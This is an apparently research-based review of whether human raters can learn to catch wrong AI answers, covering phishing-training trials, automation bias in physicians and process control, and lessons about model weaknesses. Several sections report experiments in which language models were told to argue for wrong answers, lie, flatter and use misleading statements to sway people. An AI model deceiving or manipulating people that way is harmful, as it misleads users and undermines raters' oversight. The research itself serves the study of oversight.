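In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues report a randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. Over eight months in 2023, each employee received one fake email a month, drawn from ten lures. One group saw only an error page after clicking. The other four groups saw either a page of advice or an interactive exercise with questions, and the training was either general or about the email they had just clicked on.

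Training reduced clicks by an average of 1.7 percentage points, but the choice of lure made far more difference. The table gives results for five lures, with a simple average across the four trained groups.

| Subject of the fake email | Clicked, no training | Clicked, trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Login to an account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.8% |
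| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Trained staff were about as likely as untrained staff to click on the most convincing email, which was about vacation policy. A company that compared its click rate before and after training, without an untrained group, would mostly be measuring how convincing its fake emails were. Similarly, raters' error rate might double when a new model arrives because its wrong answers are more convincing, even if the raters are as skilled as before.

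Avoiding one lure also did not protect people from the next. About 10% of staff clicked in the first month, but 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth, and hundreds clicked for the first time that month. The trial did not separate lures that resembled earlier ones from lures that did not, so it does not directly measure transfer to new kinds of lure. Someone who stopped opening links altogether would have had a perfect score, because the trial did not measure whether trained staff became more suspicious of genuine emails.

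### Why the lessons had so little effect

More than half of the visits to the training page ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of the lessons. Those who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later fake email than those who received one and did not finish it. But each additional page of advice that people completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of a later click.

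The 19% is best treated as an upper estimate of what the interactive lesson taught people, because careful people may have been more likely to finish it. Ho and colleagues think this can't fully explain the result, because people who finished the pages of advice should then have done better too. But finishing the interactive lesson required answering every question, while finishing a page of advice took one click at the bottom, so the interactive lesson may have selected for careful people much more strongly.

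An earlier trial had an even less encouraging result. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes 15 months of fake emails at a large company, where half of the participants could see a lesson after clicking. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other half. A specialist company had designed the lesson according to recognised guidelines, but reading it was voluntary.

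Lain and Jost (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, conclude that phishing exercises work mainly by reminding people that phishing exists. People who received the lessons did no better than those who received only an email warning them of the consequences of further failures. They describe phishing as a problem of attention more than knowledge, even for the employees who click most often, and found that making the training compulsory did not help.

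The phishing results may understate what raters could learn. Office workers read email while trying to do something else, whereas judging answers is a rater's whole task, and an organiser can require raters to work through the explanation before they see the next item. The raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment were also paying attention when they accepted wrong answers, so a reminder to be careful would probably have helped them less than it helps someone who clicks without thinking.

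### How soon staff need a reminder

Employees at UC San Diego Health also had to take a general security course once a year. People who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as people who had last taken it more than a year earlier. Either the course had no effect on clicking or the effect disappeared within weeks.

A longer, in-person course did better. In *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*, Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues (2020) followed 409 employees of a German land survey office. The office gave all its staff a three-to-four-hour security tutorial that covered phishing. Trainers showed example emails, asked the audience to judge them and explained the answers. The researchers then tested staff on screenshots of both phishing and genuine emails, so staff could not have scored well just by being suspicious of every email.

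Staff did significantly better on the test immediately after the tutorial and four months later than they had before it, but after six months the improvement was no longer significant. Reinheimer and colleagues then tried four kinds of reminder. A video and a set of interactive examples worked best, and six months after receiving either one, people still did better than they had before the tutorial. The office decided to send both to all staff every six months. However, people taking the test knew to look for phishing, and the San Diego trial suggests that they may use much less of what they know when a fake email arrives during an ordinary working day.

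## Feedback on past errors when an AI adviser argues for wrong answers

Unlike a phishing email, a chatbot can respond to a reader's doubts and keep defending a wrong answer for as long as the conversation lasts. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people become harder to mislead once they learn how often such an adviser has been wrong. People did become harder to mislead, but only when the experiment showed them the right answers. Even then, they seem to have learned how far to trust the adviser rather than how to recognise a bad argument.

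### Five conversations with an adviser

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. One question was what happens to the water level in a swimming pool when someone in a canoe moves a rock from the canoe into the pool (the level falls). The questions were hard enough that students got only about half of them right, as they would have by guessing.

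Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in a chat window and answered each one again. The adviser was a language model that had been told to argue for an assigned answer and was allowed to lie. In the first experiment, participants were warned that the adviser "may not always be correct" but were not told that it was an AI.

The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. A "helpful" adviser argued for the right answer in all four, a "mixed" one in two and an "unhelpful" one in none. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the participant's own answer, and Jones and colleagues counted how many participants switched. Some participants saw the right answer after every conversation, and others never saw it.

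Unsure people might switch even without a good argument. If c is a participant's confidence before the conversation, Jones and colleagues put the probability of a chance switch at:

(1 − c)/2

Someone who is 20% confident would therefore switch 40% of the time by chance, and someone who is 95% confident only 2.5% of the time.

### Results with and without feedback

The table shows how many people switched to the AI adviser's answer in the last conversation.

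| Experiment | People | Average confidence beforehand | Adviser's last answer | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, feedback | 123 | 21% | Right for about half | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, no feedback | 128 | 23% | Right for about half | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, feedback | 106 | 95% | Always wrong | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, no feedback | 97 | 95% | Always wrong | 38% | – | 48% |
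| 4, feedback | 140 | 90% | Right for about half | 90% | 55% | – |

In Experiment 1, students who received feedback followed the helpful adviser much more often than the unhelpful one. But 61% switched to the unhelpful adviser's answer just after seeing it proved wrong four times in a row, well above the chance level of about 40%. On average they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, which suggests that many followed advice from a source they distrusted.

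Experiment 2 repeated the procedure without feedback. Participants estimated that the helpful adviser made fewer errors than the other two, but an adviser's record did not affect how often they followed its advice.

Experiment 3 assigned feedback at random and made the adviser's last task harder by having it argue for the wrong answer on the question each participant had been most confidently right about. The 67% in the table therefore measures harm. It is the share of participants who, after feedback had shown them four rounds of good advice, gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. Only 21% did so when feedback had shown the adviser to be consistently wrong. Without feedback, 48% gave in to the unhelpful adviser and 38% to the helpful one, a difference that could be due to chance.

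Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and is lost when people see errors, and they find little sign that it grows. This fits the first two experiments, where the helpful adviser did about as well with feedback as without it. It fits the third less well, because feedback there raised the share of people misled by the helpful adviser from 38% to 67%. With around 50 people in each group, a difference of that size is unlikely to be chance. When people are already sure of an answer, feedback that confirms an adviser's good record may make them easier to mislead.

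### Static hints and human advisers

Instead of a conversation, the other 217 students in Experiment 3 saw a one-line hint that claimed a particular answer was correct and gave no reason. Hints were much less persuasive than conversations, but feedback had a similar effect on both. With feedback, 25% of students followed a wrong hint from a source that had been right four times, and 6% followed one from a source that had been wrong four times. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

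Experiment 4 compared AI advisers with human ones. Jones and colleagues recruited 386 people through Prolific, and 123 of them acted as advisers, arguing for whichever answer they were assigned. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5 as the AI adviser because OpenAI had withdrawn the older model. Everyone who received advice also received feedback, and every adviser was either helpful or mixed.

Across all five conversations, participants ended up with the AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start. When advisers opposed the participant in the first conversation, before the advisers had a track record, the AI persuaded the participant 83% of the time and humans 50%.

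A good record also helped only the AI. In the last conversation, 90% of participants switched answers after talking to a helpful AI adviser and 55% after talking to a mixed one, compared with 51% and 45% for human advisers. Human advisers often argued badly for right answers. They made false statements in 35% of conversations when defending the right answer, compared with 5% for the AI. One said that helium lets a balloon "defy gravity". Participants may have learned that these advisers tended to be right but still found their explanations hard to believe.

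### When a right answer is easier to defend

Jones and colleagues found that the truth had only a weak advantage in conversation, which would give raters little natural protection against wrong answers. They combined 677 first and last conversations from the four experiments in which an AI opposed the participant, because the adviser's record could not explain the result in these conversations. The AI succeeded 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 71% when it argued for the wrong one.

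Almost all of this advantage came from people who were already confident. The estimated advantage was about one percentage point for someone with 50% confidence and about 17 points for someone with 90% confidence. Confident people became much harder to sway when they were right, but only slightly harder when they were wrong. Raters can't count on starting out confident, however. Participants gave only about a fifth of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong.

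Some of the truth's advantage also came from GPT-4.5, which sometimes conceded when a participant challenged its wrong answer. It did so most often on a question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. It had to argue that the starter reached half its tenth-day size on day five, when the right answer is day nine, and it conceded in more than half of these conversations. Without the concessions, the overall advantage for the truth fell just short of statistical significance. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, although Experiment 4 also left out the questions that had caused the most trouble.

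If keeping the original answer counts as rejecting the advice, the figures from Experiment 4 can be used to calculate d′, the measure of discrimination used for raters. Participants rejected 37% of the AI's wrong answers and 22% of its right ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.44. They rejected 67% of the human advisers' wrong answers and 35% of their right ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.83. Both values are low, and the experiment was too small to establish that they differ.

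People who are undecided about a conspiracy theory seem no better protected. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 2,724 Americans discussed a theory they were uncertain about with GPT-4o. A version without the usual safeguards was as effective at raising belief in the theory as at lowering it. Participants also rated the model more highly when it argued for the conspiracy than when it argued against it.

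### Flattery and effortful thinking

Jones and colleagues used another language model to label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations. Flattery was the tactic most consistently associated with success. When the AI flattered a participant in its first message, the odds of the participant switching were about 2.5 times higher, after allowing for how the participant had opened the conversation. Misleading statements were also associated with success. Appeals to authority and phrases such as "that's a common thought" were associated with failure, but not when Jones and colleagues analysed all the tactics together.

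Fan and colleagues found nearly the reverse. In their experiment, citations and a neutral tone persuaded people, and flattery generally did not. They varied the features of written explanations, which gives better evidence of cause and effect than conversations, where an adviser may flatter someone because that person already seems ready to agree. But flattery may also work better in a friendly exchange than in a single block of text, so it would be premature to tell raters they can ignore it.

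In the first three experiments, people who scored higher on "need for cognition", a taste for effortful thinking, were harder to persuade. A score one standard deviation higher corresponded to a difference of about four percentage points, far less than the effect of feedback. People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were more accurate at first but no harder to talk out of their answers. Selecting raters by subject knowledge alone may therefore give less protection than expected.

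### What people learned from the feedback

Participants could have learned from the feedback how often this adviser was right, and adjusted their trust in all its advice. Or they might have learned what its wrong arguments looked like, which would help them accept its good advice and reject its bad advice.

The results for hints suggest that the first explanation is right. A hint contains no argument, so feedback on hints can only teach people about the source, and the adviser's record still mattered. On the main measure, the record's effect was not significantly larger in conversations than with hints. On a secondary measure, the change in participants' confidence, the effect was larger in conversations, but the difference only just reached significance. People may therefore have learned a little more from talking to the adviser.

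The last conversation of Experiment 1 tested whether participants could tell good arguments from bad ones, because the adviser was right about half the time. After four rounds of feedback, they showed no sign that they could, switching to wrong answers 82% of the time and to right ones 76% of the time. Their accuracy on the last question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it. This was a hard test because they knew little about the questions, but raters also need help most with answers they know little about.

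Seeing more corrected errors does not seem to have helped. The unhelpful group had seen the adviser proved wrong four times, yet right answers had less of an advantage over wrong ones there than in either of the other groups, as measured by changes in confidence. Jones and colleagues advise caution about this result because they found no overall advantage for right answers in that experiment.

A larger study seems at first to support the other explanation. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. On each question, an adviser was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. People who took the quiz alone scored 70%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the adviser, accuracy was 82% when it argued for the right answer and 55% when it argued for the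 wrong one.

The share of participants who chose Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while the share who chose its right answers did not fall significantly. One natural interpretation is that participants were learning to recognise wrong arguments.

A general loss of trust would produce much the same pattern, though. Suppose ten people who had been following Claude stop listening to it and rely on their own knowledge, which is right 70% of the time. Seven of them will move away from Claude's answer when it is wrong, but only three will when it is right, because the other seven would choose that answer anyway. Agreement with wrong answers therefore falls more than twice as much as agreement with right ones, even though nobody has become better at judging arguments. If lost trust explained the entire 1.6-point fall, agreement with right answers should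 have fallen by about 0.7 points per question. The measured fall was 0.45, which is close enough to 0.7 given the uncertainty in the estimates.

The study also suggests that people can lose trust in an adviser when they catch an error themselves. When participants stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer despite Claude's argument against it, the share who went along with Claude afterwards dropped from 73% to 61%. There was no such drop with human advisers. This result differs from Experiment 2, where repeated wrong advice had no effect without feedback. The difference may be because the quiz takers had money at stake, because they answered twice as many questions, or because the studies used different models. In both studies, people could only catch errors on questions they already understood.

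### A model that is usually right

Most raters work with models that are right far more often than the unhelpful adviser. These raters correctly learn from feedback to trust the model, which works against them when it is wrong. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who receives feedback on four answers has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of seeing no errors. At 99%, the chance is 96%. These raters would be like the people who had a helpful adviser, who switched to its wrong answer 67% of the time in Experiment 3 and 96% of the time in Experiment 1.

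Seeing one error would not change much either. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, compared people's changes of belief with those of an ideal reasoner, who would move by this amount after each outcome:

(f − m)/(n₀ + t)

Here m is the person's current estimate of the AI's accuracy, f is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and t is the number of outcomes seen so far, including this one. The strength of the person's initial belief is n₀, expressed as a number of imagined earlier outcomes. Someone who starts at 80% with an n₀ of 10 and then sees an error should lower their estimate by 0.8/11, or about seven percentage points. In an experiment with 240 people who saw the correct answer after every round, beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. At that rate, the person in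 this example would probably lower their estimate only to about 76%.

Even perfect learning from feedback would not stop raters from accepting wrong answers. A rater who knows that a model is right 90% of the time but can't tell its good answers from its bad ones makes the fewest mistakes by accepting every answer. The participants in Recchia and colleagues' study reasoned similarly when they sided with GPT-4 because it was usually right.

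People do not always follow an AI so readily. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help switched to the AI's wrong answer on only 1.7% of the questions they had first answered correctly. Those questions include any that the AI also got right. By contrast, the advisers in the last conversations of Jones and colleagues' study always disagreed with the participant and had instructions to win the argument.

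### A new adviser

Jones and colleagues kept the same adviser throughout each session and measured participants' answers immediately after each conversation. They did not test whether the effect of feedback lasted a day or carried over to a second adviser. Their participants were psychology students and Prolific workers with no bonus for accuracy, and none took part as professional raters. Practised raters with money at stake might learn more, although Wen and colleagues' raters were practised and had money at stake, and they still accepted most of the wrong answers on the reading task.

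The experiment by Biswas and colleagues offers the nearest evidence on transfer. The same simulated AI helped participants check grammar (30% accuracy), plan a trip (60%) and answer questions about pictures (90%), ten times each and in random order. People who finished one task with a ten-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy began the next with an estimate about three points higher, although the tasks were unrelated. Differences in how much people trust machines in general cannot explain the whole effect, because the AI's actual accuracy in the earlier task also predicted what people expected in the next one, though not when the analysis included their own estimates.

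Biswas and colleagues also describe work by Richardson and colleagues, in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones. Distrust of one model would probably carry over in part to its successor, whether or not the successor deserved it. This would change raters' response bias but not their discrimination.

Lessons about one adviser's style may not carry over to another adviser either. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 flattered participants in 40% of its conversations and GPT-5 in only 8%. When arguing for wrong answers, GPT-5 used misleading statements in 84% of conversations, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5. A rater who had learned from GPT-4.5 to be wary of compliments would rarely have seen that warning sign with GPT-5.

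When raters compare two answers from the same model, knowing how often the model is wrong does not help them choose, because its record applies equally to both answers. They need to know what its mistakes look like or which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. Feedback that gives only the right answer leaves them to work that out for themselves.

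## Teaching people where a model fails

An organiser can study a model's mistakes in advance and teach raters where they occur. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which participants had to put into words for themselves where an AI did well or badly. Only half of them got it right, and that half later performed significantly better than the rest. Mozannar and colleagues therefore wrote software to find and describe the weak areas, and taught people the results.

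### From past errors to lessons

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, break this method into four stages:

1. Run the model on questions with known answers, and separate those it gets right from those it gets wrong.
2. Use software to find groups of similar questions on which the model often fails, and to describe each group in words.
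3. Turn the descriptions into advice, such as not using the model for linear equations, and teach it with practice questions.
4. Measure whether people now do better.

Mozannar and colleagues recorded how people answered with and without the AI, then used a program to search for clusters of similar items in which people would do better than they had by always using the AI's answer, or by always ignoring it. A language model summarised each cluster. The program then searched for items outside the cluster that fitted the summary and items inside it that fitted it badly, and the language model revised the summary. For a cluster of night-time pictures of empty highways, the first summary didn't mention that the roads were empty, but a later one included this.

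Each lesson started with an example from one cluster. The learner answered it while seeing the AI's answer, and found out whether they and the AI were right. The lesson then showed the summary, the advice, further examples, and how accurate people and the AI were in that cluster. For marketing questions, the advice was to rely on the AI, which was right 92% of the time, compared with 40% for people. At the end, learners repeated the lessons they had answered wrongly.

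Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks, with about 50 Prolific workers in each condition. In one task, people decided whether a blurred road picture contained a traffic light, with help from an image-recognition model. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions from 14 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a knowledge test. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, supplied an answer and a one-sentence explanation. Some people also saw advice beside each item on whether to use the AI's answer.

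| Condition | Traffic lights, accuracy | MMLU questions, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, advice on each item | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI, lessons and advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by a statistically significant 5.4 points, but it isn't clear what people learned. One of the summaries described "city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which fits almost any road picture. Another group had simpler lessons, in which they learned only whether they and the AI were right on each example, and scored 80.4%. The 2.2-point difference between the two kinds of lesson is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 1.9 points. Practice with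 feedback may therefore explain much of the gain.

The lessons made no difference on the MMLU questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that this was partly because GPT-3.5 had so much more knowledge than the participants, and partly because its explanations often included signs of doubt, with some including a statement that the question lacked the information needed to answer it. Participants needed no lesson to distrust those answers, but persuasive wrong answers don't include such signs.

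The comparison group had also received much of the lesson. Before starting, everyone saw a card listing the model's accuracy in several subjects, including 85% for management and marketing, 43% for machine learning and 42% for global facts, and most of the lessons were about subjects too.

There was also little accuracy to gain. The card listed the model's accuracy as 42% to 44% in its three weakest subjects and the average person's as 50%. If people also scored 50% in those three subjects, someone who had always followed the model would gain about seven points there by ignoring it. Averaged over 14 subjects, that gain is 1.5 points, too little for an experiment of this size to detect.

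### Coverage and error ratio

Stringham and colleagues set out to explain the MMLU result. They first asked whether the model's errors formed patterns worth teaching, and they measured this in two ways:

coverage = wrong answers in the pattern / all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the pattern / right answers in the pattern

Coverage measures how much of the problem a lesson would address, and the error ratio measures how strong a warning the pattern gives. Suppose a model answers 1,000 mathematics questions and gets 200 wrong. The table shows three possible patterns.

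| Pattern | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems with several steps | 150 | 450 | 75% | 0.33 |
| Division of fractions | 40 | 50 | 20% | 0.80 |
| Leap years | 4 | 1 | 2% | 4.00 |

Most of the model's errors are in problems with several steps, but a warning about these problems is weak because the model gets only 25% of them wrong, compared with 20% of all questions. A warning about leap years is strong but rarely applies. Fractions are probably the best choice for a lesson, because the model gets 44% of fraction questions wrong and they account for a fifth of its errors.

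Even so, a rater should not reject every answer about dividing fractions. That would catch 40 wrong answers but throw out 50 right ones, so accuracy would be 79%, compared with 80% for accepting everything. Rejecting a whole group raises accuracy only if its error ratio is above 1. Below that, raters can use the pattern to decide which answers to check carefully, which helps only if they can check them.

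Stringham and colleagues treated a pattern as teachable if its error ratio was at least 0.5, which means that the model gets at least one answer in three wrong. The tests already sorted questions by subject or skill, so they did not need software to find such patterns. Among the MMLU health subjects, two met the threshold for GPT-3.5 and contained 36.7% of its errors in that area. All five mathematics subjects met it, so the lesson there would be that the model was bad at mathematics. Because teachable patterns existed, a lack of them cannot explain why the lessons had failed.

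### Whether software finds the right patterns

Stringham and colleagues next tested whether the software had described the patterns badly. They tried four methods on errors whose patterns they already knew, and had another language model score how well each description matched the known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). In the simplest method, they gave GPT-4o all the questions the model under study had got wrong and asked what the questions had in common. The basic version of this method had average scores from 2.9 to 4.5, depending on the model and the test. The clustering method of Mozannar and colleagues never averaged more than 3.25.

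In their judgement, a description that scores 4 is usually detailed enough to teach, while one that scores 3 often leaves out something important. For errors in abstract algebra, the clustering method produced a description about "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", which would not help anyone decide which answers to check. Another method described errors in multiplying and dividing fractions as mainly about addition and subtraction, so a rater who learned that description would check answers to the wrong kind of problem.

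A method scores higher for finding known patterns, but its score doesn't drop if it invents others. A list with a good score could therefore contain false warnings, and raters would have no way to tell which were false.

### Predicting when the model will fail

Stringham and colleagues also objected to how Mozannar and colleagues measured success. Someone may correctly decide not to trust the model but still not know the answer, so their final accuracy doesn't show what they have learned. Stringham and colleagues instead asked people whether they would use the AI for a given question, would not use it, or were uncertain.

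The researchers first tried to recruit through Prolific, but even after they rewrote the instructions, only two of six people in a pilot gave answers they trusted. They then recruited 20 doctoral students in language technology and friends of those students. Each participant judged 20 MMLU questions, studied the descriptions that Mozannar and colleagues had used, and judged the same 20 questions again. Eighteen of the 20 participants did better the second time, and the average gain was large, at 0.88 standard deviations.

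No group judged the questions twice without the lessons, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions again. The scoring also favoured the second round. Stringham and colleagues included five questions that fitted none of the lessons, which participants got right by recognising that no lesson applied. Nobody could do this before hearing the lessons, so the score on these questions started at 0%. It then rose to 63%, which would add about 16 points to the average across all 20 questions. Participants with graduate training in computer science gained 11 points overall and the others gained 20, so these five questions may account for most of the improvement.

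Results for individual subjects moved in both directions:

| Subject | Correct predictions before lessons | After lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

People improved most on subjects that a lesson named. On other subjects, they sometimes applied a lesson that seemed related. They had learned that GPT-3.5 did well on sociology, and Stringham and colleagues think many of them assumed it would also do well on moral scenarios, where the card for the earlier experiment listed its accuracy as 44%. Participants predicted failure on 16 of the moral scenarios questions before the lessons and on only three afterwards.

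Raters who apply a reassurance too widely accept bad answers, which is worse than wasting time checking good ones because they applied a warning too widely. A course that teaches only weaknesses would avoid some of this risk, although raters might still assume that anything the course leaves out is safe.

### Why a list of weaknesses ages

The same study shows how quickly such lessons can go out of date. Stringham and colleagues also examined MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 problems sorted by the skills that American schools teach up to about age 14. GPT-3.5 had five teachable patterns on these problems, containing 37.6% of its errors, while GPT-4o had only one, containing 11.2%. These figures leave out one skill on which accuracy was zero. Both models are now old, but the difference between them would matter to anyone planning a course.

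A rater who had learned all five of GPT-3.5's patterns perfectly and then started to judge GPT-4o's answers would have spent time doubting answers that were mostly right, because at least four of the five patterns no longer met the threshold. A new list for GPT-4o would have been shorter and easier to remember, but it would have covered fewer of the errors, because almost nine in ten lay outside the model's one teachable pattern.

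As models improve, their remaining weaknesses also become harder to notice. If a model is right 99% of the time, a kind of question it gets wrong 5% of the time is five times as risky as the average. But its error ratio is only 0.05, so a rater would have to check about 20 answers to find one error. Stringham and colleagues accept that lower thresholds may be necessary for very accurate models, and for subjects such as medicine, where a rare mistake can do serious harm.

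Lists of this kind describe the questions a model tends to get wrong, not the arguments that make its wrong answers convincing. So they don't help a rater choose between two of the model's answers to the same question, and neither does its overall record. The organiser also needs a new set of questions with known answers for each model, and raters have to forget the old list as well as learn the new one.

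### Practice with an aid that sometimes fails

More general training, which teaches people to expect failures and to check for them on any topic, might stay useful longer. Engineering psychologists tested this kind of training long before chatbots existed, using automated aids that advise operators of complex equipment.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 24 engineering students look after a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the cause and proposed a repair. The students could check its diagnosis by clicking to see tank levels, gas flows and graphs. The researchers warned all of them that the aid could fail and told them to check it. For half the students, the aid also failed during practice, giving no alarm for two of the ten faults.

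The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled most correctly, but gave no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth and a false diagnosis for the last. When the aid first missed a fault, 80% of the students who had only received a warning overlooked it too, compared with 18% of those who had met such failures in practice. At the second miss, the rates were almost the same (22% and 18%), because the warned students had learned from experiencing the first one.

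Practice with missed alarms did not protect students from the false diagnosis. About 74% of them followed it, in roughly equal proportions in the two groups. Bahner and colleagues report the reverse pattern from an earlier experiment with the same kind of simulation. People who met false diagnoses in practice checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful when the aid reported no fault. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include a failure of every function that people rely on. The results are discouraging for far transfer in rater training, because practice with one kind of failure did not protect people against the other, even though both came from the same aid and the researchers had warned everyone about failures in general.

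The benefit can be large when people practise on the same kind of failure they meet later. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, gave 88 students a similar task that ended with a false diagnosis from the aid. Among students who had already seen the aid make such a mistake, 4.5% followed the false diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of the others. The number of correct diagnoses in between, five or 20, made no significant difference. Students who had seen an early mistake also kept checking more of the relevant readings throughout a two-hour session (97% against 92%), even as their trust in the aid partly recovered. The experiment did not include a test on a later day.

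More checking did not always prevent the error. Five of the 11 students who followed the false diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong, but four of those five seem not to have taken in what they saw. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of research on these errors, concludes that excessive reliance on decision aids affects experts as well as beginners and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Reichenbach and colleagues' result suggests that training can make such errors rarer, but some remained even in that experiment.

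Checking was also easier with the spacecraft than it is for many AI answers, because the students had trained for hours to diagnose faults without the aid and the readings were enough to determine whether a diagnosis was right. Recchia and colleagues' participants had no such readings, and after 20 minutes of checking they were more confident in wrong answers than they had been at the start.

### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

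*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

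According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Other physicians, who did not know which group each answer came from, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unchanged recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unchanged recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

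These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If both groups scored the same on those cases, the flawed recommendations lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. Physicians therefore remained vulnerable to serious errors after the course, even though it had covered critical evaluation and they were free to ignore the AI.

The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every physician had taken it. Untrained physicians might have done worse, or just as badly. The trial also doesn't measure discrimination in the sense used for raters, because its main scores don't show how often physicians rejected correct advice.

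A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), trained all participants the same way and added warnings for half. Its 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. The physicians with warnings saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test. Beside each recommendation, they also saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw the recommendations alone (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

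The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the case-by-case warnings together, so either could have produced the gain. The warnings seem the likelier cause, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show which three recommendations are wrong. But advice on each item did not help in Mozannar and colleagues' MMLU experiment. People who received it without lessons scored five points lower than people who received neither, though the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. That advice depended only on which cluster a question belonged to, whereas the physicians' traffic light rated the recommendation itself. Such a rating can track a new model's errors more closely than a list of weak subjects, but only if the models that produce it don't also rate those wrong answers as reliable.

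## Whether inoculation improves judgement or only raises suspicion

Inoculation teaches people in advance how others might use arguments to make wrong answers convincing. Unlike a list of one model's weak subjects, this lesson could in principle still apply when the topic or model changes. Psychologists have tested inoculation mainly on news headlines and social media posts. Most experiments find that people then rate false items as less reliable, but researchers disagree about whether people also get better at telling false items from true ones.

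### A warning and a weakened attack

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccines. A vaccine contains a weakened virus, which prompts the body to make antibodies against the real one. McGuire expected people who had refuted a weak argument against one of their beliefs to resist a strong argument better. Early experiments tested this on "cultural truisms", beliefs so widely shared that people had never needed to defend them.

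An inoculation treatment warns people, which gives them a reason to prepare, and shows them a weakened example with a refutation. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) define inoculation as requiring the example, so a warning alone or a list of tips does not qualify.

Some treatments target a single claim, such as a falsehood about climate change. Others target a technique, such as quoting a fake expert, and illustrate it with topics that people may never see again. Treatments can also be passive, where people read the refutation, or active, where they produce it themselves. McGuire expected active treatments to protect people better.

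Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022), in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, argue for teaching people about the techniques behind misleading content, because these stay largely the same while the content changes constantly. They cite a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains that found inoculation increased resistance to persuasion by an average of d = 0.43. Here d is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, not the discrimination measure d′. Resistance to persuasion is not the same as good judgement, since someone who ignored all arguments would be very resistant.

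### Learning about fake news by making it

The best-known active treatment is *Bad News*, a free browser game that more than a million people have played. It takes about 15 minutes. The player starts as an anonymous internet user, sets up a fake news site, and chooses posts and replies on a simulated Twitter. The aim is to gain followers without losing credibility, and a meter tracks each.

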